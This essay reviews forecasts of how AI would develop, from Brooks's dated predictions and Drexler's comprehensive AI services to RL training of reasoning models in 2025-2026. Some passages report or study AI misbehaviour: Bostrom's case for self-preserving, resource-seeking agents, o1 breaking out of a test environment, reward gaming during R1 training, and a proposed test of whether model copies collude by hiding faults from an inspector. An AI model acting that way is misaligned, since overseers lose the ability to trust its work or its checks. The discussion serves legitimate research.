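In January 2019 the journalist Karen Hao suggested in *MIT Technology Review* that the era of deep learning might be ending. She had tracked how word use changed in the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, an online repository, up to November 2018. She found a move from hand-written rules to machine learning around 2000, a rise in neural networks from the early 2010s, and then growing interest in reinforcement learning.

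None of these trends showed deep learning in decline. The forecast came from a longer pattern that Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, described to Hao. Neural networks led in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. If each decade had its own technique, the 2020s should have a new one, though Domingos did not say which.

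This was a reasonable use of history. A person who looked only at the leading technique in 1985 or 1995 would have made a bad forecast. But six decades are a small sample, and deep learning improved more steadily with added computation than any of the earlier techniques had, which Hao's word counts did not measure. The paper counts would also have been a poor guide to what came next. Reinforcement learning was the newest rising topic, so anyone who extended the curves would have expected agents trained by reward to take over, and nothing in the counts suggested that predicting text would soon matter more.

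The forecast was wrong. Domingos's list has entries as broad as "neural networks", and by that standard the dominant technique did not change between the 2010s and the 2020s, even though the leading training method shifted from supervised learning to self-supervised pretraining.

### Brooks's dated list

Rodney Brooks also expected something else to succeed deep learning, and his list of dated predictions from January 2018 is the most specific version of that view. His view is not entirely independent of Marcus's, because the two co-founded a robotics company. The table covers the list's entries on AI software and compares Brooks's own verdicts with grades based on the original wording.

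| Entry | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict | Grade on the original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics grumble about the limits of deep learning | By 2017 | Right | Right, but it had already happened |
| The technical press reports those limits | By 2018 | Right | Right |
| The popular press starts saying that the deep learning era is over | By 2020 | Right | Doubtful |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | No earlier than 2021 | Too pessimistic | Too vague |
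| A "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right, because of LLMs | Date right for LLMs, but "beyond deep learning" not met |
| Press and researchers move past the Turing test | No earlier than 2022 | Right | Right, but cautious |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Laboratory no earlier than 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic | Roughly right |

The entry about the popular press predicted headlines, so it could come true even if deep learning flourished. In January 2020, Brooks (2020) thought the press was "still not quite at the tipping point". A year later, Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, decided that "we are there". His main example was a story in *The Economist* about people starting to understand AI's limitations after years of hype. That story described disappointment with a technology rather than the end of its era. Hao's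 article was a better example, although Hao wrote only that the end might be near. Brooks can fairly claim that the mood he predicted arrived, but it was a poor guide to what came next, since ChatGPT appeared less than two years after he marked the entry as correct.

His most debatable claim is that LLMs were the "next big thing", though the case for it is better than it first looks. LLMs came to dominate public attention in 2023, the earliest year he had forecast for the next big thing. He had also said that papers on the idea would already have been published, and the paper that introduced the transformer had come out in 2017. He admits he was lucky with the year.

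His own comments at the time count against him. In January 2021, seven months after GPT-3 came out, he saw no real candidates for the next big thing. He put GPT-3 among the "overhyped stupidities" of the year, likened it to a ouija board and wrote that its rants would keep it out of any serious product. He thought the successor might come from work on common sense or on attention, by which he meant the way a child facing a locked door concentrates on the lock, not the transformer mechanism of the same name. In January 2024 he wrote that a year earlier, soon after ChatGPT's release, he had still thought it would "perhaps be neuro-symbolic AI".

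LLMs are also deep learning by Brooks's own account, which traces them in a single line from the artificial neurons of 1943 through the deep networks of 2012. His 2018 comment about a "new poster child" still fits them, but the prediction as worded in the entry is unfulfilled. It has until the end of 2027 to come true.

Brooks is if anything too hard on himself about the conversational agent. His 2018 entry described an agent that carries long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns. In January 2024 he accepted that ChatGPT had met the second condition but not the first, because it could remember only the text in front of it. In January 2026 he marked the whole entry as too optimistic and said such an agent would need a memory for past events and probably a model that keeps updating itself. Neither requirement was in the original entry. By spring 2025 ChatGPT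 could draw on a user's earlier conversations, which is a patchy form of long-term context. His date was therefore about right, but he was wrong about how the agents would reach people. He expected smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo to bring them quickly into homes, whereas most people first used them by typing into a web page or an app.

Most of the list's robotics entries have "no earlier than" dates, and progress has been too slow to prove them wrong. In mid-2026 Brooks declared two of them correct ahead of time because he was confident that no robot would be helping elderly people in and out of bed, or carrying parcels from the van to inside the front door, before 2028. He took little pleasure in being right, since he had hoped that governments would fund the research. His dates for dexterous hands, an AI with an ongoing existence like a mouse's, and a robot that seems as attentive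 as a dog range from 2030 to 2048.

In 2018 Brooks expected something beyond deep learning by 2027. In 2025 he predicted that researchers would try many replacements for the artificial neurons in today's LLMs, but that no clear winner would emerge by 2036. The basic design of these neurons dates from 1960, and he thinks the cost of training gives researchers a strong reason to try replacing them.

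## The forecast of many specialised services

Marcus and Brooks doubted that deep learning would be enough. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, assumed that progress would continue and asked what form the resulting systems would take. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected a large collection of systems that each did particular jobs, whereas much of the writing on AI safety at the time assumed a single, very capable agent with its own goals. He wrote the report between December 2016 and November 2018, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published it in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

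### How separate services could become general

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined a service as an AI system that delivers limited results for a task, using limited resources and time. Drexler's main example was translation. An excellent translator might need to know a lot of chemistry, history and psychology, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. He concluded that an AI system could know a lot about the world without long-term aims in it.

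Drexler expected general ability to come from automating AI research. This research consists of tasks that people do, such as designing, training and testing networks. If AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over these too, and eventually AI tools will be able to build a new service whenever someone asks for one. A collection that can always add whatever it lacks is general as a whole, even if every part is narrow. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services (CAIS). *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides from the same month, describes the "C" in CAIS as providing the generality that the "G" stands for in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

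Drexler also sketched how people could use such a collection as if it were one system. A neural network can turn each request and each service into a vector, a list of numbers that marks a position in a many-dimensional space. Training would put requests close to the services that handle them well, so the system would only have to look up the nearest ones. Such searches were already practical on a large scale, and one algorithm of the time could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. A request that fell into a gap between services would go to a slower service that built new ones.

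### The single agent he argued against

The older picture goes back at least to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he argued that an agent with almost any long-term goal would have reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its own abilities. Drexler, who worked in the office next door to Bostrom's, wrote his reply there.

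Drexler thought an agent that rewrote itself and had its own goals was possible but had little practical use, because services could do what people wanted, such as driving cars and proving theorems, without one. In his slides, he also said he expected a system to become more focused on its task as developers optimised it harder, not more powerful and more general as in the single-agent picture.

Parts of Drexler's forecast are hard to get wrong. He wrote that AGI would probably arrive anyway "unless actively prevented", and that general agents offered as services "are surely useful" and count as part of CAIS. By that standard, almost any product a company sells is a service. His remarks on specialisation are easier to check. He wrote that "Generality is a challenge, not a default," and found it difficult to imagine what it could mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge.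 Researchers were struggling to transfer skills between similar video games, so he saw no reason to train one undifferentiated system on everything from witty conversation to driving.

The best reply, Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), came within weeks and argued that many tasks do not divide neatly. To write the post, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to combine them, and more efficient still if the combined system could pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. This describes the appeal of few-shot prompting well, and Ngo wrote it 16 months before the GPT-3 paper. He was less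 accurate about how such a system would be built, because he relied on the common expectation that it would come from RL agents in simulated worlds.

Shah expected specialised services to come first, because systems assembled from designed parts tend to be ready sooner and need less computation. He thought a single system trained as a whole would later do better at most tasks, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing.

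### Drexler's review of his own report

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler went back through the report section by section. He thought its abstract model fitted the facts quite well, although the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". The table summarises his comments on the form of AI systems.

| Claim in the 2019 report | Drexler's comment in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself | Holds: developers use LLMs to help train LLMs |
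| A system can be skilled at a task without still learning | Holds, and models can also learn a great deal without acting |
| A system with broad knowledge can keep to a narrow task | Holds, though the methods that keep it there have flaws |
| Training agents in human-like environments gives them useful skills | Less necessary: models gained such skills with little or no action |
| Specialised systems provide specialised services | Not what happened: one general technology provides many services |
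| One general agent is more complex to build than a set of services | Significantly weakened, but not decisively |
| General agents offer no compelling value | So far a world of services, but general agents now look easier to build, and likely |
| Systems with broad abilities coordinate narrower ones | Holds in practice, as developers combine models and tools |
| Tasks draw on a flat pool of services as they arise | Stable patterns of delegation are closer to current practice |

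His biggest admission is that he had imagined a different system behind each service, whereas a single LLM turned out to do many of the jobs. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, because a developer can fine-tune or prompt a general model for a narrow job. That is true, but it reverses the order in the 2019 report, where general ability came from combining narrow parts.

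Drexler also conceded that agents built on LLMs might be "more directly accessible than previously thought". The report had argued that packing every ability into one agent would be harder than coordinating many services, but LLMs did pack very broad abilities into one system. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be more valuable. One reader replied that a person who simply wants more money would pay a lot for an agent that could earn it by any means, with hardly any supervision. A set of limited services, the reader argued, would help a business that already knew what it wanted to make, but would not earn money for this person.

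Two of Drexler's smaller predictions from 2019 have done well. He expected neural networks to use conventional software, as people do, for jobs such as symbolic mathematics and physical simulation, and today's models routinely run programs. He also drew attention to a 2017 translation system with a "mixture of experts", in which one component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. DeepSeek's R1 and many other LLMs now use a version of this design. Drexler took it as evidence that intelligent systems divide their labour, but developers train all the experts together as parts of one model, and nobody decides in advance what each expert will do. Ngo had said in 2019 that he had no objection to a modular AGI, but he disputed the idea that people would specify the modules, or even understand them.

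### Barnett's criticism and Kokotajlo's reply

Matthew Barnett, who researches and forecasts AI progress, also revisited the report in 2023 and argued that it had neglected foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report had given him the impression that companies would train a new model from scratch for each job, and that automation would spread slowly from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive.

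He used invented prices to show why this would be wasteful. If automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, automating ten costs $10 trillion. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost $1.009 trillion. Companies would therefore automate almost nothing for a long time and then a great deal at once.

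Barnett expected some specialisation to survive, because a small model made for one job is cheaper to run than a large general one. But he also expected that only a few companies could afford to train the general models, and that most important AI systems would descend from those models. He saw this as an update to Drexler's model and did not think it refuted the model's core.

Drexler has a fair defence on concentration, since a section of his report describes automated research as compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. The adaptation of different AI systems from the same model is a bigger problem for him. He wanted AI systems to check one another's work and relied on differences in their knowledge, histories and objectives to prevent collusion, but systems adapted from the same model may share its flaws.

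Barnett still gave Drexler credit for predicting millions of separate AIs rather than a single giant system with one purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had published his story about 2026 two years earlier, thought Barnett had this backwards. He pointed out that all the copies of ChatGPT were identical, had the same memories from training and largely the same values, and received the same upgrades. People who expected a single agent to take over the world had always assumed that it would copy itself, so the existence of many copies was no evidence against their view. Drexler had described a modular world of AI products that people could combine like software. The field could have gone that way, Kokotajlo wrote, but "instead we have three big labs with three big foundation models".

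Barnett replied that GPT-4 was a limited service of the kind Drexler had described, since it did not plot or coordinate with other copies of itself to reach long-term goals. He added that its values could vary with the prompt, which Kokotajlo partly accepted. They were largely arguing about different things, because Kokotajlo's evidence showed that the copies had a common origin, while Barnett was asking whether they had a common purpose. A company can hire a thousand graduates of the same school without their acting as one, although copies of a model are far more alike than graduates are.

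Kokotajlo had been less committed to a single view of how AI would develop before GPT-3 became widely known. In June 2020, his *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) listed narrow research tools and code-completion software among the things that might arrive before AGI, though he called the list a speculative brainstorm.

### The systems of 2025 and 2026

Events have favoured Kokotajlo on common origin. The strongest public systems in December 2026 still come from three companies. Anthropic's chatbot and its programming agent, Claude Code, are built on the same models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a long video game, the kind of breadth Drexler had found difficult to imagine in one system. In 2023 Kokotajlo said that millions of different fine-tuned versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, would count in Drexler's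 favour, but the leading products do not look like that.

Supporters of the many-systems view point out that no model is best at everything, and *Position* (2026) uses this to argue for teams of agents. But differing strengths among general models are weak support for a separate system for each job. The paper concedes that most AI research centres on single models and that nobody has proved teams superior overall. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) recommends diverse teams and warns against continuing in "the individual paradigm". *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes societies of specialists in place of one general model. All three papers call for the field to change course, which suggests that it has not been developing as Drexler forecast.

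Specialised models still lead in some fields. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and the best AI weather models forecast only the weather. They learn from measurements of proteins or the atmosphere, and ordinary text contains little of this information. Specialised models also remain in use because they are cheaper, as Barnett expected. Using modest hardware, the winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest came close to GPT-6.2's score, though under different rules. Even in that contest, the best-documented systems start from a pretrained language model.

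Teams of agents are the best evidence for Drexler's forecast. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork AGI" that could emerge from a network of agents with complementary skills. It gives an important role to shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents use tools and communicate with one another. In early 2026 tens of thousands of agents were posting on Moltbook, a social network built for them. Most earlier demonstrations had involved tens or perhaps hundreds, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 443*. The agents discussed, among other things, moving an agent from Claude 4.5 Opus to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. If an agent can change its model while keeping its notes and its owner, the model is a replaceable part, much as Drexler would have expected. However, these were general assistants chatting, which does not show that they could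 divide up a difficult job.

When developers do add structure around a model, the advantage can be short-lived. The system built around Claude Opus 5 that first mastered the public ARC-AGI-3 games led for only about four months, until GPT-6.2 Astra did as well without added structure. Shah predicted this order of events in 2019. This is only one case, and puzzle games may suit a single model better than running a company would.

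Personal agents fit Drexler's definition of a service least well. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that many Moltbook agents ran on, can work on its owner's computer with access to email, files and other accounts. Unlike a translation service, it has no natural point at which its work is finished. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about the dangers of AI, gives the current version of the single-agent argument. It argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and that companies want agents because their customers do. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 breaking out of a test environment to fix a broken test. Commercial demand for agents is now plain, so Drexler was wrong if he meant that general agents would have little value. If he meant this only of agents that rewrite themselves and pursue their own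 ends, the products of 2026 do not contradict him, because people buy them to carry out instructions.

In *Import AI 441*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. Clark is right about how people first used these systems, so Drexler was partly right about the direction. He was mostly wrong about the mechanism, because broad ability came from training one model on very varied data. The model in his report assumed nothing about how fast automation would proceed, so it gives no date to check. In January 2026 he restated his view in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, writing that "intelligence is a resource, not an entity" and that people can steer it through structured workflows. That may be good advice, but it is a claim about what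 people could build, so it would not be proved false if companies ignored it.

### An observation that would decide between them

Counting agents cannot settle the dispute because, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes, a closely coordinated group of agents could, at the extreme, consist of copies of one. The answer depends on how copies behave when their jobs put them on opposite sides.

An experiment could test whether copies of a model behave more like Drexler's separate services or Kokotajlo's single entity. One copy would write software for a supplier and another would inspect it for the customer, and both would gain if the inspector kept quiet about a fault. An equally capable model from a different developer would inspect the same software. If the copy reported faults as often as the other developer's model, each copy would be behaving like a service tied to its own task, and Drexler's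 picture would hold despite their common origin. If the inspector protected the other copy by reporting fewer faults, and especially if this got worse as models became more capable, Kokotajlo's description would be better. Because a copy might miss a fault that it would have made itself, the test should use faults that it reliably finds when it has nothing to gain by staying silent.

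## Whether today's systems bear out the rival forecasts

The leading AI systems of December 2026 use ideas from every camp of 2020. Developers still begin by training a network to predict text, as supporters of larger language models expected. They then apply RL, the method behind the game-playing agents. The finished model works through hard problems slowly, as Bengio wanted, and it can run programs and use proof checkers, which Marcus counts as symbolic tools. How much credit each camp deserves depends on how much its idea contributes, which researchers have been able to measure in part since 2024.

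### How a checkable reward trains a model

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes RL with verifiable rewards in detail. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it on questions in mathematics, programming and logic without showing it any worked reasoning.

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, setting out its reasoning before the final answer.
2. Software scored every answer. It compared a mathematical result with the known one, or ran a program on test cases, and gave some reward for using the right format. Nothing scored the reasoning itself.
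3. For each question, the algorithm compared the 16 rewards with one another. An answer's advantage, A, was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

4. The algorithm changed the parameters so that the tokens of above-average answers became more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. It also limited how far a single update could move the model.

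If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward, ignoring the reward for format, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

After 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had become much longer, and it had started to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek made the released model, R1, with thousands of readable examples and several more rounds of training. The last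 round of RL also used models that estimate how helpful or safe an answer is, but only for its final 400 steps, because longer use made R1 more likely to score well without giving better answers.

Supporters of RL and supporters of pretraining can both cite R1-Zero. It came to double-check its answers during RL without being taught to, but it already scored 15.6% after pretraining alone, and without that ability there would have been few right answers for RL to reward.

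### Computation spent on the answer

OpenAI had announced a similar gain four months earlier in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), with far less detail about the training. OpenAI's ordinary model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average, and o1 solved 74%. The accuracy of o1 rose smoothly with more RL and when the finished model spent longer thinking about each problem.

A user could also spend computation on extra attempts. Taking the most common answer out of 64 raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Extra attempts also helped a version of o1 that OpenAI trained for a programming olympiad. The model scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, and would have scored 156 if OpenAI had picked those submissions at random. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

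The scaling laws of 2020 covered only the computation used in training, but researchers who built game-playing programs knew well that computation during play also improved performance. A 2026 lecture from Stanford's deep reinforcement learning course, CS224R, compares o1 with the poker and Go programs of 2017, which played far better when they could search before each move. The game researchers, and Sutton with his emphasis on search, deserve credit for this part of the mechanism, although o1 searches by writing text, which the Go and poker programs did not do.

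The effect has since grown. Tillman (2026) notes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving when given far more computation per task than they ever used in training.

### Whether RL adds abilities or brings them out

If RL only brings out what a model already learned from text, pretraining deserves most of the credit for reasoning models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises that 1% to 50%, pass@1 rises by 49 percentage points, but pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%.

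The team compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models caught up and then solved more. On one mathematics test, a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version after 128 attempts. In one RL run, first-attempt accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. The pretrained models could solve nearly every problem that the RL versions could.

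With so many attempts, some right answers could be lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to some of the hardest questions. For 24 of the 25 school mathematics problems they checked, the pretrained model had produced at least one sound solution. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass all its tests.

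Their title question has had several replies. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places where RL changes a model's answers. They used a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, which solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on the first attempt, and its RL version, which solved 19.3%. They had the pretrained model generate answers, but inserted the RL version's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the pretrained model begin with "Alright", as the RL version usually did, was enough to recover 35%.

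This is weaker evidence that RL adds very little than it first appears, because one early token can redirect everything after it. Answers written in this mixed way were nearly twice as long as the pretrained model's own. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the pretrained model's most probable tokens at the points of disagreement, most of the benefit of the later changes disappeared. The pretrained model could carry out most of each solution, but it needed RL to choose the right direction at the few points that mattered.

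Other experiments test whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a study by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but never showed them a combination such as f(g(x)). After RL, the models could work out combinations they had not seen. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which a player must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. Their models learned to handle larger sets, and kinds of expression that had not come up in training.

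But a similar test in *Select and Improve* (2026) gave the opposite result to that of Yuan's group. RL extended the model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had seen some two-part examples before RL began. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had every separate skill it needed. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL could greatly improve a single skill, for instance raising accuracy by nearly 70 percentage points on problems about rotating polygons, but accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

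A chess experiment offers the best explanation of why the results conflict. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human games, then on examples of reasoning written in chess moves, and finally with RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it sometimes reinforced wrong moves too. A study could therefore find either effect, depending on how hard its problems were for the model.

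The same experiment shows why developers don't skip pretraining. Shen and colleagues wrote each chess move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, so a network choosing tokens at random would produce a particular move about once in 43 million attempts and would almost never earn a reward. The odds would be even worse in ordinary language, which is far larger than chess notation. Models with a lower pretraining loss also did better after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more games improved faster during RL.

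These studies suggest that RL makes rare successes common and can join known skills into longer solutions, but seldom produces an entirely new strategy. That supports the pretraining side on where most of the knowledge comes from. It does less to settle which side deserves the credit for reasoning models, because a solution that turns up once in 256 attempts is of little use to a person who can't tell which attempt it was. The studies also used small models and short training runs by 2026 standards. Yue and colleagues thought much larger runs, better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might give a different result, and developers have since tried all three.

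### How developers divide their computation

Developers' use of computation shows where they now expect improvement to come from. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research company SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computation. In that estimate, pretraining's share fell from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for RL and other later training rose from 5% to 55%.

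These shares cover all the companies' computation, including serving customers, so they do not show how much pretraining or RL went into any one model. They may also overstate the shift to RL. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their maximum speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL, where the model spends most of its time writing answers. If SemiAnalysis counted chip-hours, its ratio of about eight to one in favour of RL would be nearer four to one in operations performed. Figures for single models are rare, but Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the software company Cursor used more computation on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

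The best evidence of what the shift achieved comes from Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, whose 2020 scaling laws covered only pretraining. He wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 in reply to a proposal that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss. He called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it does not reflect RL at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his comparison for OpenAI's models, which uses an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests.

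| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which fits SemiAnalysis's account that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model and got 18 months of progress from later training alone. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI instead relied on more pretraining, using about ten times as much as for earlier models, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. OpenAI soon retired the model. On Anthropic's index, better pretraining gained 10 points over GPT-4o and RL gained 22. Scores also rose at Anthropic, where three Claude Sonnet models with almost identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training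 with OpenAI's* (2026). The evaluations did not all use the same settings, so a 3-point difference may mean little, but a 22-point difference is too large to dismiss.

This counts against the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, in which more of the same training would be enough, but it does not show that pretraining has stopped producing gains. Radar Digital also reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in measured ability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November improved sharply on both loss and ability. The two used to move together closely enough for forecasters to predict one from the other, but they no longer do so reliably.

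RL may not keep its present share. It gets little information from each attempt. R1-Zero, for example, could write more than 30,000 tokens and receive only a verdict of right or wrong. In reply to pessimism about RL's cost, Epoch AI says that there is little data on how RL scales and that its efficiency has probably improved a lot since o1 and o3. It is also unclear whether the best share for RL keeps growing with the budget. It did in the chess experiment, from 5% to 32% for one small model, but in the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), it grows at first and then shrinks.

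### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton restated the case for RL in their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argued that AI had gained breadth by learning from human data, but that this data could not take it far beyond what people already knew. They expected future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own actions, with rewards based on real results, such as a person's heart rate or exam marks, rather than on a human judge's opinion of an answer. Their main example was DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more through RL.

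Silver and Sutton's 2025 forecast differs from the one in *Reward is enough*, the 2021 article in which Silver and colleagues doubted that designers could give an agent much knowledge in advance. By 2025 Silver and Sutton took it for granted that human data had supplied a great deal of knowledge, and predicted that experience would overtake it. If agents do come to learn mainly from experience, that will confirm the 2025 forecast but not the 2021 article's view of how agents would get started.

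Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He objected that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal of their own that would make one action better than another. They also stop learning once people start to use them. He accepted that language models use enormous amounts of computation, as he had recommended in *The Bitter Lesson*. But they also rely on enormous amounts of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as general methods had overtaken hand-built chess programs.

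Sutton's complaint about goals fits a pretrained model better than one trained by RL, since R1-Zero did learn to prefer answers that turned out to be right. Training has also moved in the direction he wanted. Lambert shows data from one day of an RL run at Microsoft AI, covering a million attempts at tasks. A typical mathematics problem took 7 minutes and one turn, while a typical software task took 93 minutes and 249 turns, in which the model repeatedly acted and observed the result. Such software tasks are much closer to Sutton's idea of experience than exam questions are.

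Other features of this training fit Silver's forecast less well. When no automatic check exists, developers often use another language model to grade the work, so the reward still comes indirectly from human writing. Most released models also don't learn from use, since their parameters stay fixed and memory features only add notes to the model's input. The strongest public systems all still start from human text. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience more directly.

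### Tools, symbols and mathematical proof

Gary Marcus claimed vindication in a July 2025 essay, "How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI". He argued that these models did much better on hard tests when they could write and run code, and that code is symbol manipulation, with the variables and exact operations he had asked for. In his view, companies had built hybrid systems without admitting it.

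He is right that the tools are symbolic and that they help, but the way the models are trained supports his side more strongly. The programs that check a mathematical answer or run software tests are made of explicit rules, and DeepSeek chose them over neural networks for judging reasoning because a model could not game them as easily. Reasoning models therefore owe part of their ability to symbolic programs that are used only in training.

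Marcus's 2020 forecast, however, was about what a network could not do without built-in symbols, and R1-Zero tests it directly. The model solved most AIME problems in plain text, without a calculator, program or proof checker. A language model that controls when a program runs is using symbols as a person with a laptop does, and using a laptop doesn't show that the person could not reason without it. If "hybrid" covers every model that can use a calculator, almost no outcome could have counted against a forecast of hybrid systems.

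Mathematics allows a closer comparison, because some systems write proofs in ordinary words and others in a formal language such as Lean, where a computer checks every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's AlphaProof, which works in Lean, and its geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. No system that reasoned in ordinary language had yet done as well, so the hybrid camp was ahead.

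Systems that relied on formal checking kept their lead for a year. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits. Harmonic, a start-up, also solved five with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. Systems could therefore reach that level with or without formal checking.

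The checker adds certainty. Expert graders had to read the proofs written in ordinary language to judge whether they were right, whereas a Lean proof that passes is right, provided the formal statement matches the original problem. This matters more as models attempt results that few people can check, and it addresses Marcus's complaint about reliability better than his claim about reasoning. AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model, RL and a symbolic checker, so both Silver and Marcus can reasonably cite it as evidence for their views.

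### World models and other designs

LeCun's approach has produced working systems, though on a small scale. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting abstract summaries of missing parts, much as he had proposed. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen. This supports his claim that a system can learn something useful about physical movement from video. But V-JEPA 2 falls far short of the general common sense he expected to follow, and language models have meanwhile improved at common-sense questions without using his method.

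DeepMind's Genie 3, released as a research preview in August 2025, instead generates a moving world that a person or an agent can explore for a few minutes. Such worlds might one day supply the varied experience that XLand lacked. So far, both kinds of world model have served mainly as components or training environments, and neither has replaced the language model in a leading general system.

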